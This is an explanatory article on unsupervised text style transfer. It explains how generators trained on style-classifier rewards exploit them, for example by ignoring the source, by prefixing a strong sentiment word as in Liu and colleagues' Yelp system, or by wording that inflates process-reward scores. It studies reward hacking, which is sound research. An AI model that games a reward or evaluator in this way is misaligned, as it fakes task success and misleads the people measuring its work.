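# Exploitation of attribute classifiers used as rewards in text style transfer

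## Changing a sentence's style without paired examples

Text style transfer is a natural language processing task in which a system changes one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment or formality, while keeping the rest of its content. For example, a system might have to turn a complaint from the business review site Yelp, "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service", into praise. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) built several systems for this in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* and printed their outputs side by side. One produced "we sit down and we got some great and quick service", which is close to what a person would write. Another searches the positive reviews for a sentence with similar content and returns it unchanged. It produced "i got a veggie hoagie that was massive and some grade a customer service", which is positive and readable but describes a different visit.

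A sentiment classifier is given only the output, so it cannot detect whether the output keeps the content of the original sentence. Li and colleagues trained one on the same reviews. It assigned 95.4% of the retrieval system's outputs to the requested sentiment, against 85.7% for the system that wrote the good rewrite. The retrieval system scored only 0.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human rewrites that runs from 0 to 100. A developer who trained a system only to raise the classifier's score would be steering it towards outputs like the retrieval system's, which match the requested sentiment but lose the original content.

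### The task and its data

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines the task as learning $p(t' \mid s, t)$, the probability of an output text $t'$ given a source text $t$ and a desired attribute $s$. The model that learns this, the generator, must produce text that shows the target style, keeps the content of the source, and reads fluently, as though a person had written it. Any two of these are easy to meet without the third. For example, a system can keep the content and fluency by copying its input, or get the style and fluency by answering every request with the same cheerful sentence.

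The ideal training data would be sentences paired with human rewrites in another style. With enough pairs, the task becomes a kind of translation. But people seldom write the same thing in two styles, and paying them to do so is expensive. Most research therefore uses non-parallel data, which consists of two collections of sentences, one per style, with no sentence paired with its rewrite. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) put most existing studies in this category and gave the scarcity of pairs as the reason.

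Non-parallel data leave more open than they seem to. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, treated every sentence $x$ as the product of a style $y$ and a content $z$. Sentences that share their content then follow the joint distribution

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid y_1, y_2) = \int p(z)\, p(x_1 \mid y_1, z)\, p(x_2 \mid y_2, z)\, dz,$$

whereas two separate collections reveal only $p(x_1 \mid y_1)$ and $p(x_2 \mid y_2)$. They show what negative sentences look like and what positive sentences look like, but not which goes with which. Shen and colleagues showed that recovering the joint distribution is possible only if different styles always produce different distributions of sentences. They also gave a simple case where it fails. If the content is a perfectly round cloud of points (a standard Gaussian) and a style is a rotation of the cloud,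 every rotation yields the same cloud, and no amount of data will tell which one took place. With a mixture of differently shaped clouds the mapping becomes recoverable. Real language is presumably irregular enough to help in the same way. Still, an output can resemble the target collection perfectly and have nothing to do with its source.

The standard sentiment datasets come from reviews. Shen and colleagues took 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from Yelp, labeling a sentence positive if its review had more than three stars and negative if it had fewer. Because the stars rate the whole review, the label may not fit every sentence in it. They acknowledged that this was an oversimplification and dropped reviews of more than ten sentences, where neutral remarks are more common. Even so, human judges found 37 of 500 sampled test sentences neutral. Li and colleagues used a somewhat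 smaller Yelp dataset and a similar one from Amazon product reviews, and hired crowdworkers to rewrite every test sentence with the opposite sentiment.

The usual source of sentence pairs for formality is Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), which Rao and Tetreault (2018) introduced in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*. They took informal sentences on two topics from a question-and-answer forum and paid crowdworkers to rewrite each one formally, with four experts reviewing the work. The corpus has about 110,000 pairs.

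| Dataset | Attribute | Training data | Human versions for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, as used by Li and colleagues | Sentiment | 270K positive and 180K negative sentences | One for each of 1,000 sentences |
| Amazon, as used by Li and colleagues | Sentiment | 277K positive and 278K negative sentences | One for each of 1,000 sentences |
| GYAFC, from Rao and Tetreault | Formality | 52,595 pairs on entertainment and music; 51,967 on family and relationships | Four for each of 2,748 informal and 2,101 formal sentences |

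GYAFC has the paired sentences that the field otherwise lacks, but work on unsupervised transfer deliberately ignores the pairing in training. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, treated its formal and informal sentences as unrelated collections of about 52,000 each. *Exploring Contextual Word-level Style Relevance for Unsupervised Style Transfer* (2020) also ignored the pairing during training. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, used the pairs only to score finished outputs. This setup is artificial, but it allows methods meant for styles without pairs to be tested on a style where human rewrites are available for comparison. The corpus remains a standard benchmark. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) evaluates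 on its test sentences, using a formality classifier fine-tuned on GYAFC itself.

### The usual measures

For the target style, researchers train a style classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a sentence has a given attribute (hence its other name, attribute classifier). Transfer accuracy is the share of outputs that it assigns to the target style. For $N$ outputs $\hat{y}_i$ with target styles $s_i$ and a classifier $C$,

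$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat{y}_i) = s_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier's label matches the target and 0 otherwise. When Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers on style transfer, 14 of them used a small one-layer convolutional network as this classifier.

Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, showed why classifier accuracy is not enough to evaluate style transfer. They compared how one model rewrote a complaint about a restaurant host as a positive sentence at different points in training. After half a pass through the data, the model's accuracy was 0.87, but it turned the complaint into "the food is the best and the food is the". After seven and a half passes, the output at least mentioned the host and the table, as the original had, but accuracy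 had fallen to 0.58.

Content therefore needs a measure of its own. The most common is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues devised for machine translation in 2002. It counts how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in a human reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right).$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for outputs that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Self-BLEU is the same calculation with the source sentence in place of the reference, so it needs no human rewrite. A higher self-BLEU does not always mean a better transfer. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, human rewrites of Yelp sentences scored 22.5 against their sources, while a copy of the input, which transfers nothing, scored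 100.

Embedding similarity is more tolerant of changed wording. A model turns each sentence into a vector, $e(x)$, in such a way that sentences with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure is the average cosine of the angle between source and output:

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e(x_i)\cdot e(\hat{y}_i)}{\lVert e(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(\hat{y}_i)\rVert}.$$

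Pang and Gimpel computed the vectors by averaging ready-made word vectors, giving rarer words more weight. In the restaurant host example, similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.81 during the same part of training in which accuracy fell.

Perplexity stands in for fluency. It expresses how improbable a language model finds a text of $T$ words,

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

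and researchers commonly read a lower value as more fluent, although an unnatural string of common words can score low too. Nine of the ten surveyed papers that measured fluency at all used it.

### Whether sentiment is a style

Researchers disagree about whether changing sentiment counts as style transfer. Troiano and colleagues give the example of "this restaurant has awesome pizza" and "this restaurant has awful pizza", which have the same style in the everyday sense but make different claims. They agree with Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, who argued in 2018 that if sentiment is part of a sentence's meaning, then a request to change the sentiment and keep the meaning contradicts itself. Krishna and colleagues also separate the two, reserving "style transfer" for rewrites that paraphrase the source and using "attribute transfer" for those that change sentiment. They left the sentiment datasets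 out of their experiments.

The defence of sentiment transfer depends on a narrower definition of content. Li and colleagues asked the system to keep only what is independent of the attribute, such as which properties of a restaurant the reviewer discusses. By that definition, the sentence about "great and quick service" has kept its content, since it is still about sitting down and being served, and only the verdict has changed. This is a reasonable instruction to give a person, but some edits are still hard to judge. Guu and colleagues gave the example of changing "my son enjoyed the delicious pizza" to "my son hated the delicious pizza", which makes the son's opinion negative but still describes the pizza as delicious.

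The narrower notion is also hard to measure with a formula. Embedding similarity and self-BLEU compare whole sentences, so they penalize a system for the change it had to make, and a perfect sentiment rewrite will normally score lower than an unchanged copy of the input. People also find the task difficult. Li and colleagues had raters grade crowdworkers' rewrites for grammar, content and sentiment, and counted a rewrite as successful if it scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on all three. By this standard, 75% of the Yelp rewrites succeeded, but only 44% of the Amazon rewrites did.

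Sentiment remains the most popular test case, largely because it is convenient. Star ratings provide free labels for hundreds of thousands of sentences, and the sentiment often depends on only a word or two. *Rethinking Text Attribute Transfer* (2019) gives a Yelp example in which replacing "rude" with "good" is enough to turn a negative sentence positive.

Formality is easier to separate from meaning. One GYAFC pair turns "Gotta see both sides of the story" into "You have to consider both sides of the story", which gives the same advice. In a sample of 50 rewrites, Rao and Tetreault found that 47% paraphrased a phrase, 46% changed capitalisation, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded a contraction. None of these edits has to alter what the sentence claims. A good formal rewrite can therefore score high on both content and style, so a loss of meaning is easier to blame on the system. Such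 losses were common in 2020, when Krishna and colleagues reported that human raters accepted fewer than a quarter of the formality outputs of two leading systems as paraphrases.

The formality label, however, is vaguer. Rao and Tetreault's first formality classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings of their sentences, and 0.56 after they retrained it on 10,000 more judgements. Liu and colleagues left style out of their human evaluation on GYAFC because annotators could not reliably tell formal from informal. It is easier to tell which of the two collections a sentence came from. Krishna and colleagues trained a large pretrained classifier that did this with 94.8% accuracy.

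### The classifier as a substitute for pairs

When pairs exist, training raises the probability that the generator gives to the human rewrite. Without pairs, the training signal has to come from somewhere else, and a style classifier can supply it. Two collections of sentences, each labelled with a style, are enough to train the classifier, so it requires no further annotation. It can score any sentence, including those with no human-written reference. It is also accurate on the dataset it comes from. The sentiment classifier of Shen and colleagues, for example, labelled 97.4% of Yelp sentences correctly.

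Researchers were also already using the classifier to evaluate their systems. Liu and colleagues point out that measures that need only the source and the output can serve directly as rewards, and that most recent work at the time used such a measure for transfer accuracy. The style reward is the classifier's score for the target style, used as a reward.

Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to large language models in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, which also starts from a shortage of pairs. For sentiment, they sorted Yelp reviews into five levels by star rating, with 130,000 texts at each level, and trained a classifier on these unpaired reviews. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write candidate rewrites and kept those that the classifier placed at the requested level. They trained a smaller model first on the surviving pairs, then with a reward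 that includes the classifier's probability for the target level.

The 97.4% figure, however, applies to sentences that people wrote. A style classifier learns to separate two collections of human sentences, and it can use any feature that differs between them. Li and colleagues found this problem with Amazon reviews, where some kinds of product attract mostly praise and others mostly complaints. When their systems wrote negative reviews of products that the training reviews mostly praised, the classifier often mislabelled them. Across the systems they compared, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and human ratings of sentiment was 0.99 on Yelp and −0.04 on Amazon. Those systems were not trained against the classifier. A generator that is can produce sentences unlike any in either collection, and the classifier will still score them.

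## How a style classifier's score trains the generator

A neural generator learns by processing a small batch of sentences, measuring how far its outputs fall short, and adjusting its parameters to do slightly better. The style reward is one of those measurements. *Style Transformer* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives a full training algorithm for such a system, and a single step of it shows where the classifier's score is used.

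### One training step

Suppose the batch contains the complaint "the food 's ok, the service is among the worst i have encountered", and the target style is positive. The first half of the generator, the encoder, turns the source sentence $x$ into a series of vectors. The second half, the decoder, writes the output $y$ from those vectors one word at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so the probability of the whole output is

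$$p_\theta(y \mid x, s) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $s$ for the target style.

The style classifier then takes $y$ and returns $p_C(s \mid y)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ has the target style. The style loss is

$$L_{\text{style}}(\theta) = -\log p_C(s \mid y).$$

The loss is 1.61 for an output with a 0.2 probability of being positive and 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would change this loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The classifier's parameters stay fixed during this step. After many such steps, Dai and colleagues' system rewrote the complaint as "the food 's delicious, the service is among the best i have encountered".

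The style loss did not produce that result alone. Dai and colleagues add it to two others. If $s_x$ is the style that the source already has, these are

$$L_{\text{self}} = -\log p_\theta(x \mid x, s_x), \qquad L_{\text{cycle}} = -\log p_\theta(x \mid y, s_x).$$

One training objective teaches the generator to reproduce a sentence when the requested style is the one the sentence already has. A second teaches it to recover the source sentence from its own output.

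### Three signals with similar names

Papers on style transfer use "discriminator" and "adversarial" for classifiers that take different inputs and have different effects on training.

| Signal | Input to the classifier | What the classifier learns to separate | What the rest of the system learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | The output | Sentences in one style from sentences in the other | Outputs with a high score for the target style |
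| Real/fake discriminator | The output, or the decoder's internal states while writing it | Human sentences in the target style from transferred ones | Outputs that the discriminator cannot tell from human sentences |
| Adversary on the hidden representation | The encoder's vector for the source | Sources in one style from sources in the other | Vectors that do not reveal the source's style to the classifier |

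Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, put a style classifier on the output. Their system made up new sentences instead of rewriting existing ones. Its generator $G$ takes a content vector $z$ and an attribute code $c$, such as "positive", and its style loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = -\mathbb{E}_{p(z)\,p(c)}\left[\log q_D(c \mid \tilde{G}(z, c))\right],$$

where $q_D$ is the classifier and $\tilde{G}(z,c)$ is the generated sentence in a form that allows gradients to pass. The content vector is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, so no source sentence enters this loss at all. The link to real sentences comes from a separate reconstruction loss, for which an encoder turns a sentence into $z$ and the generator has to reproduce it. The classifier needed little labelled data. With 2,837 labelled sentences from film reviews, 85.1% of the generated sentences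 had the requested sentiment according to a separate classifier, and with 250 the figure was 70.7%.

A real/fake discriminator estimates whether a person wrote the sentence. Shen and colleagues trained one for each style. The loss for the first is

$$L_{\text{adv}_1} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log D_1(h_1^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(1 - D_1(\tilde{h}_2^{(i)})\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of sentences in the batch, $h_1$ is the sequence of the decoder's internal states as it reproduces a human sentence in style 1, and $\tilde{h}_2$ is the sequence as it converts a style 2 sentence into style 1. Training the discriminator lowers this loss. Training the encoder and generator raises it, while keeping their reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ low:

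$$\min_{E,G}\ \max_{D_1, D_2}\ L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\left(L_{\text{adv}_1} + L_{\text{adv}_2}\right).$$

All the human sentences given to $D_1$ are in style 1, so it can easily pick out an output with the wrong sentiment. Its score therefore reflects style, but also grammar, topic, length and any other way the outputs differ from the human sentences.

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on Yelp. Hu and colleagues' method reached 87.7% transfer accuracy and a self-BLEU of 65.6, against 79.5% and 12.4 for Shen and colleagues' method. But its positive outputs had a higher perplexity, 239.8 against 52.7. It replaced sentiment words and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, producing phrases like "maintenance is equally hilarious". Yang and colleagues attributed this to the classifier, which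 rewards changes of sentiment and has no mechanism to keep the sentence fluent. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training signal.

The adversary on the hidden representation never receives the output. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, wanted the encoder's vector to hold the content of a sentence without its style. They trained a classifier with parameters $\theta_c$ to predict the style label $l_i$ from the vector $E(x_i)$, and trained the encoder, with parameters $\theta_e$, to leave that classifier as uncertain as possible:

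$$L_{\text{adv1}}(\theta_c) = -\sum_i \log p(l_i \mid E(x_i)), \qquad L_{\text{adv2}}(\theta_e) = -\sum_i H\left(p(\cdot \mid E(x_i))\right),$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the classifier gives every style the same probability. The target style then has to come from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues tried a separate decoder for each style, and a single decoder that receives a learned vector for the style.

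An encoder can exploit this signal by learning to defeat one particular classifier without removing the attribute information. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) trained encoders of this kind with the adversarial loss at several strengths. At a strength of 0.1, the adversary's accuracy in predicting sentiment dropped to 57.6%, not far above chance, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, recovered the sentiment of test sentences with 94.5% accuracy. Even at a strength of 10, with the adversary at 51.9%, the new classifier reached 85.2%. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports the same pattern for personal attributes of writers, with a substantial amount of information remaining after adversarial training that had seemed to work perfectly.

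### Getting a gradient through discrete words

A classifier's score on the output text is hard to use for gradient descent, which needs small changes in the generator's parameters to produce small changes in the score. A small parameter change usually leaves the chosen words the same, so the score does not change, but when a word does change, the score jumps.

One solution is to average word embeddings. The classifier's first layer replaces each word $v$ with a vector $e(v)$. Instead of choosing a single word at position $t$, the system passes on the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities $p_t(v)$:

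$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, e(v).$$

If the generator gives "great" a probability of 0.7 and "slow" 0.3, the classifier receives a point between the two vectors, closer to "great". That point moves smoothly as the probabilities change. With the other positions held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_C(s \mid \tilde{e})}{\partial p_t(v)} = g_t \cdot e(v), \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial \log p_C(s \mid \tilde{e})}{\partial \tilde{e}_t}.$$

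Every vocabulary word therefore has its own number at each position, which estimates how much the score would rise if the generator made that word more likely there. Liu and colleagues used this method for their style reward because it provides a signal for each token (a word or part of a word). That precision also makes it easy to find a single word that changes the classifier's decision.

But an averaged vector generally matches no actual word, and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences has not been trained on such inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore sharpened the probabilities gradually during training until nearly all the weight fell on one word. Shen and colleagues sharpened them heavily from the start. Yang and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the probabilities to imitate sampling. Dai and colleagues also tried Gumbel-softmax, but it slowed training and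 brought little improvement, so they used the plain probabilities.

The other solution, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and needs no gradient from the classifier. The generator samples an actual sentence, the classifier scores it, and the score $r(y)$ scales the update:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s)\right].$$

A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, and $r(y)$ multiplies every term in that sum, so the reward is a sentence-level signal. If "we got some great and quick service" scores 0.95, the gradients for "we", "got" and "great" are all multiplied by 0.95. It takes many samples to show that "great" was responsible for the score. Estimates from single samples vary widely, and Yang and colleagues give this as the reason that training can become unstable. However, REINFORCE works with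 any score, including BLEU and other measures that have no gradient. Liu and colleagues used it for their similarity and fluency rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) describes a way to share out the credit. For each partial sentence $y_{1:t}$, the generator samples several complete endings, and the scoring models rate the results. If $f(y_{1:t})$ is the average rating, the reward for word $t$ is the difference that the word made:

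$$r_t = f(y_{1:t}) - f(y_{1:t-1}).$$

This comes closer to a token-level signal, but the system has to generate and score many extra sentences for each output.

Most current systems instead apply one training signal to the whole output. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training large language models, samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. *Think Twice* (2025) uses a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the resulting number to every token in the output. Comparing outputs within the group reduces the noise in the signal but doesn't make it specific to individual tokens.

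### Fixed and updated classifiers

Either route can use a classifier trained beforehand or one that keeps learning alongside the generator. *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) used a pre-trained classifier, and its generator also learned directly from the human rewrites in GYAFC, a paired formality dataset. When the classifier's loss was added to training, the share of outputs that this same classifier accepted as formal rose from 77.4% to 80.1%. BLEU against the human rewrites fell from 26.3 to 24.0, so the style reward drew the generator somewhat away from the rewrites even though it was also training on them.

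When a classifier keeps learning from the generator's outputs, the labels on those outputs matter. Hu and colleagues, who describe the two models as collaborators, label each output with the attribute they requested. If the generator writes an odd sentence when asked for a positive one, the classifier learns to treat the odd sentence as positive.

Dai and colleagues set the models against each other. One version of their classifier learns to reject transferred outputs as examples of the target style, and another puts them in an additional class for generated text. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* starts from an ordinary style classifier and then continues its training with the loss

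$$L_D = -\frac{1}{K}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(1 - D(y_{\text{model}}^{(k)})\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log D(y_{\text{human}}^{(k)})\right],$$

where the human sentences all have the target style. This has the same form as the loss of Shen and colleagues, so the style classifier turns into a real/fake discriminator in the course of training. Liu and colleagues kept their classifier fixed on some datasets and trained it against the generator on others. What such updates achieve is a matter for a later section.

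### Why the style reward ignores the source

None of these choices changes what the classifier takes as input. For a target style $s$, the average style reward over all source sentences is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[\log p_C(s \mid y)\right].$$

The source $x$ affects which outputs the generator is likely to write, but it does not appear in the reward, $\log p_C(s \mid y)$. Let $y^*$ be the string with the highest score among all strings up to the maximum length. For every source sentence,

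$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\left[\log p_C(s \mid y)\right] \le \log p_C(s \mid y^*),$$

and a generator that always writes $y^*$ reaches this limit. The best possible output is therefore the same for every input, and no faithful rewriter can earn more than a generator that ignores its input completely. Fu and colleagues recognized the danger early, remarking that a model could easily reach 100% transfer accuracy by generating nothing but words typical of the target style.

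The problem is wider than a single repeated answer. Let $q_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_\theta(y \mid x, s)]$ be the distribution of outputs over all sources taken together. Then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y q_\theta(y) \log p_C(s \mid y),$$

so the reward depends only on which sentences come out and how often, and not on which source each one came from. Imagine a perfect rewriter whose outputs someone shuffles, so that a complaint about a dentist comes back as praise for a pizzeria. The style reward stays exactly the same.

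A real/fake discriminator has the same gap. It discourages repeating one sentence, because human reviews are varied, but it cannot detect outputs shuffled among inputs, because shuffling leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Shen and colleagues stated explicitly that they matched the transferred sentences to the target collection "as a population". *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) addressed the same problem in images with CycleGAN, a system that converts pictures from one collection to resemble another. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021) recounts that CycleGAN's designers argued that adversarial losses alone cannot guarantee that an individual input leads to its desired output, so they added cycle consistency. The adversary on the hidden representation does not close the gap either,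 since an encoder that gives every sentence the same vector would satisfy its objective perfectly.

GRPO compares several outputs for the same source, but this does not help preserve content either. Suppose four rewrites of a complaint about slow service have style rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the first two outputs each receive an advantage of +1. If one of them is "the service was quick" and the other is "great pizza", training reinforces both equally, although only the first is still about the service.

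Some classifiers take a second input, but it is usually the target style. The discriminator of Dai and colleagues is called "conditional" for this reason. Gu and colleagues also compute their style rewards from the generated text alone. One of these rewards compares the text's vocabulary with words characteristic of the target style.

The style loss is needed to make the system change its input, but the reconstruction losses are what make it keep the content. Dai and colleagues tested this by removing their losses one at a time and retraining on Yelp. The conditional version of their full system reached 93.6% transfer accuracy and a BLEU of 17.1 against human rewrites. Without the cycle loss, accuracy rose slightly to 94.2%, but BLEU fell by half, to 8.6. Without the self-reconstruction loss, the system wrote a single word whatever the source and target style. Without the style loss, it copied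 its input, with an accuracy of 3.3% and a BLEU of 22.9.

Hu and colleagues saw something similar in generated sentences. They added a loss that trains the encoder to recover the content vector $z$ from the output. With this loss, switching the sentiment code turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without the loss, the same switch turned "the acting is bad" into "the movie is so much fun", which has the right sentiment but a different subject.

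A reward can include the input directly. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses the reward $\log p_{\text{ind}}(x, y)$, based on a variant of the Turing test, to train language models to answer questions. This reward depends on the question $x$ as well as the response $y$, so the best response can differ between questions. This is harder to do for style transfer, because a discriminator could learn what a genuine source and rewrite look like together if it had examples, but non-parallel data contain no such pairs.

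### A score learned from human sentences

A flawless style classifier would still accept the shuffled outputs. Real classifiers also make errors, and training a generator on their scores tends to seek those errors out. A style classifier with parameters $\phi$ learns by solving

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(y, s) \sim \text{human text}}\left[-\log p_\phi(s \mid y)\right],$$

whereas the generator's style reward favours whatever solves

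$$\max_{y \in V^{\le T}} \log p_\phi(s \mid y),$$

where $V^{\le T}$ is the set of all strings of up to $T$ words from the vocabulary $V$. The difference in scale is enormous. Hu and colleagues had a vocabulary of 16,000 words and a limit of 15 words per sentence, which allows about $10^{63}$ strings. Their corpus contained about 1.4 million sentences, and only a few thousand of their training sentences had sentiment labels.

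Suppose the classifier's score for a string $y$ is $r(y) + \varepsilon(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the score a careful reader would give and $\varepsilon(y)$ is the classifier's error. The classifier's high accuracy on human reviews is weak evidence about $\varepsilon(y)$ for other strings. A search for the highest score favours strings where $\varepsilon(y)$ is large and positive, and the more strings it covers, the more likely it is to find some. An ordinary two-style classifier also has no "neither" option. Its two probabilities must add up to 1, so it assigns a sentiment even to nonsense, sometimes with high confidence.

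No generator searches all $10^{63}$ strings, because its reconstruction training, and in newer systems its pretraining, makes most of them very unlikely. The style reward still pushes the generator towards the classifier's errors whenever some are within reach. There is evidence of this from image generation, where *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GARDO, a method based on the idea that exploitation often occurs where the reward model is highly uncertain, because the generator learns to produce samples there and receives inflated scores for them.

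## Small edits that flip the classifier

A style classifier can misclassify text that is very close to ordinary text, sometimes only one word different from the source sentence. Liu and colleagues encountered such errors while developing a system that rewarded content and fluency as well as style. They published scores for both the versions that went wrong and the final one.

### A strong word at the front

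Their generator was OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that had already learned to continue text fluently. They gave it the source sentence followed by a marker for the target style, and took whatever it wrote next as the output. Training had two stages. The first combined the style reward with a reconstruction loss and a cycle loss. The second replaced the cycle loss with direct rewards for content and fluency, which gave the generator four rewards to raise:

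$$r_{\text{style}} = \log p_C(s \mid y), \qquad r_{\text{sim}} = P(x,y)^{0.25}\,\cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big),$$

$$r_{\text{fluency}} = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(y), \qquad r_{\text{natural}} = \log D(y).$$

Here $C$ is a convolutional style classifier, $e$ is a pretrained sentence embedding, and $P$ lowers the reward when the output's length differs from the source's. PPL is perplexity according to another copy of GPT-2, and $D$ is a real/fake discriminator trained alongside the generator. On Yelp, the weights were 2 for style, 20 for similarity, 2 for fluency and 0.5 for the discriminator.

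Liu and colleagues also trained a Yelp version without the fluency reward and the discriminator. It found a shortcut. It put a word with strong sentiment at the start of the output and left the rest of the source sentence almost or entirely unchanged. The usual measures gave no warning:

| System on Yelp | Transfer accuracy | Accuracy without the first word | BLEU against human rewrites | Perplexity |
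|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage only | 91.7 | not reported | 18.7 | 392 |
| Without fluency reward and discriminator | 95.2 | 58.4 | 20.7 | 353 |
| With all four rewards | 94.2 | 88.2 | 20.7 | 292 |

The version with the shortcut beat the first-stage system on accuracy, BLEU and perplexity. It had the same BLEU as the final system and slightly higher accuracy. Its accuracy was also far higher than that of the human rewrites, since the evaluation classifier assigned only 70.7% of those to the target sentiment.

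Liu and colleagues exposed the trick by deleting the first word of every output and rerunning the evaluation classifier. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 58.4%. The same deletion lowered the final system's accuracy by only 6 points, presumably because a legitimate rewrite sometimes begins with a sentiment word too. The 58.4% is well above the 4.1% scored by unchanged copies of the input, so many outputs must have contained other edits, though the deletion test does not show whether those edits were good.

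The printed examples of the trick come from a variant that used BLEU as its content reward and was more prone to the trick than the final system. Given "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one", the variant produced "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one", while the final system produced "just a great patty cooked like a home one", which a person could have written. Each output changes one word of the source, but the ungrammatical one has a similarity score of 94.6 and the better one only 88.5, probably because "just" contributes less to the sentence's embedding than "frozen" does. A reward for similarity to the source therefore favours the edit that changes the meaning least, even when the task is to change part of the meaning.

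*Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies a similar test to process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution. Training with GRPO raised a generator's average reward on competition problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the solutions without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The share of correct answers stayed near zero throughout training, so the other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either.

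### How one word outweighs a complaint

An invented classifier makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose it gives every word $v$ a fixed weight $w_v$ and adds up the weights of the words in a sentence, so that the log-odds of positive sentiment are

$$z(y) = \sum_v n_v(y)\, w_v, \qquad p_C(\text{positive} \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(y)}},$$

where $n_v(y)$ is the number of times $v$ occurs. Let "rude" have a weight of −2, "cold" −1, "polite" 0.7, "warm" 0.3 and "great" 5, with 0 for all other words. The source is a complaint about a restaurant.

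| Invented output | Log-odds | Probability of positive | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter was rude and the soup was cold (copy) | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| great the waiter was rude and the soup was cold | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| the waiter was polite and the soup was warm | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| the waiter was great and the soup was cold | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The rewrite that reverses both complaints gets a lower reward than the sentence that keeps both and adds "great", because the classifier measures only how strongly the words are associated with positive reviews. A polite waiter and warm soup are mild praise.

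The gradient points the same way from the start. If this classifier receives averaged word vectors, the gradient for a vocabulary word is $(1-p)\,w_v$, where $p$ is the current probability of positive sentiment. When the output is a copy of the complaint, the gradient is 4.8 for "great" and 0.67 for "polite", so training pushes the generator about seven times as hard towards "great" as towards "polite".

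The invented classifier ignores word order, so it doesn't favour the front of the sentence, and it gives its highest score to the output in which "great" replaces "rude". The content reward favours an insertion at the front because it leaves all nine source words in place. The style reward does little to offset this, since its logarithm flattens as the probability approaches 1. Moving from 0.88 to 0.98 raises it by only 0.11. With the weights that Liu and colleagues used on Yelp, a similarity advantage of about 0.011 cancels that gain, and the two patty sentences differed by 0.061.

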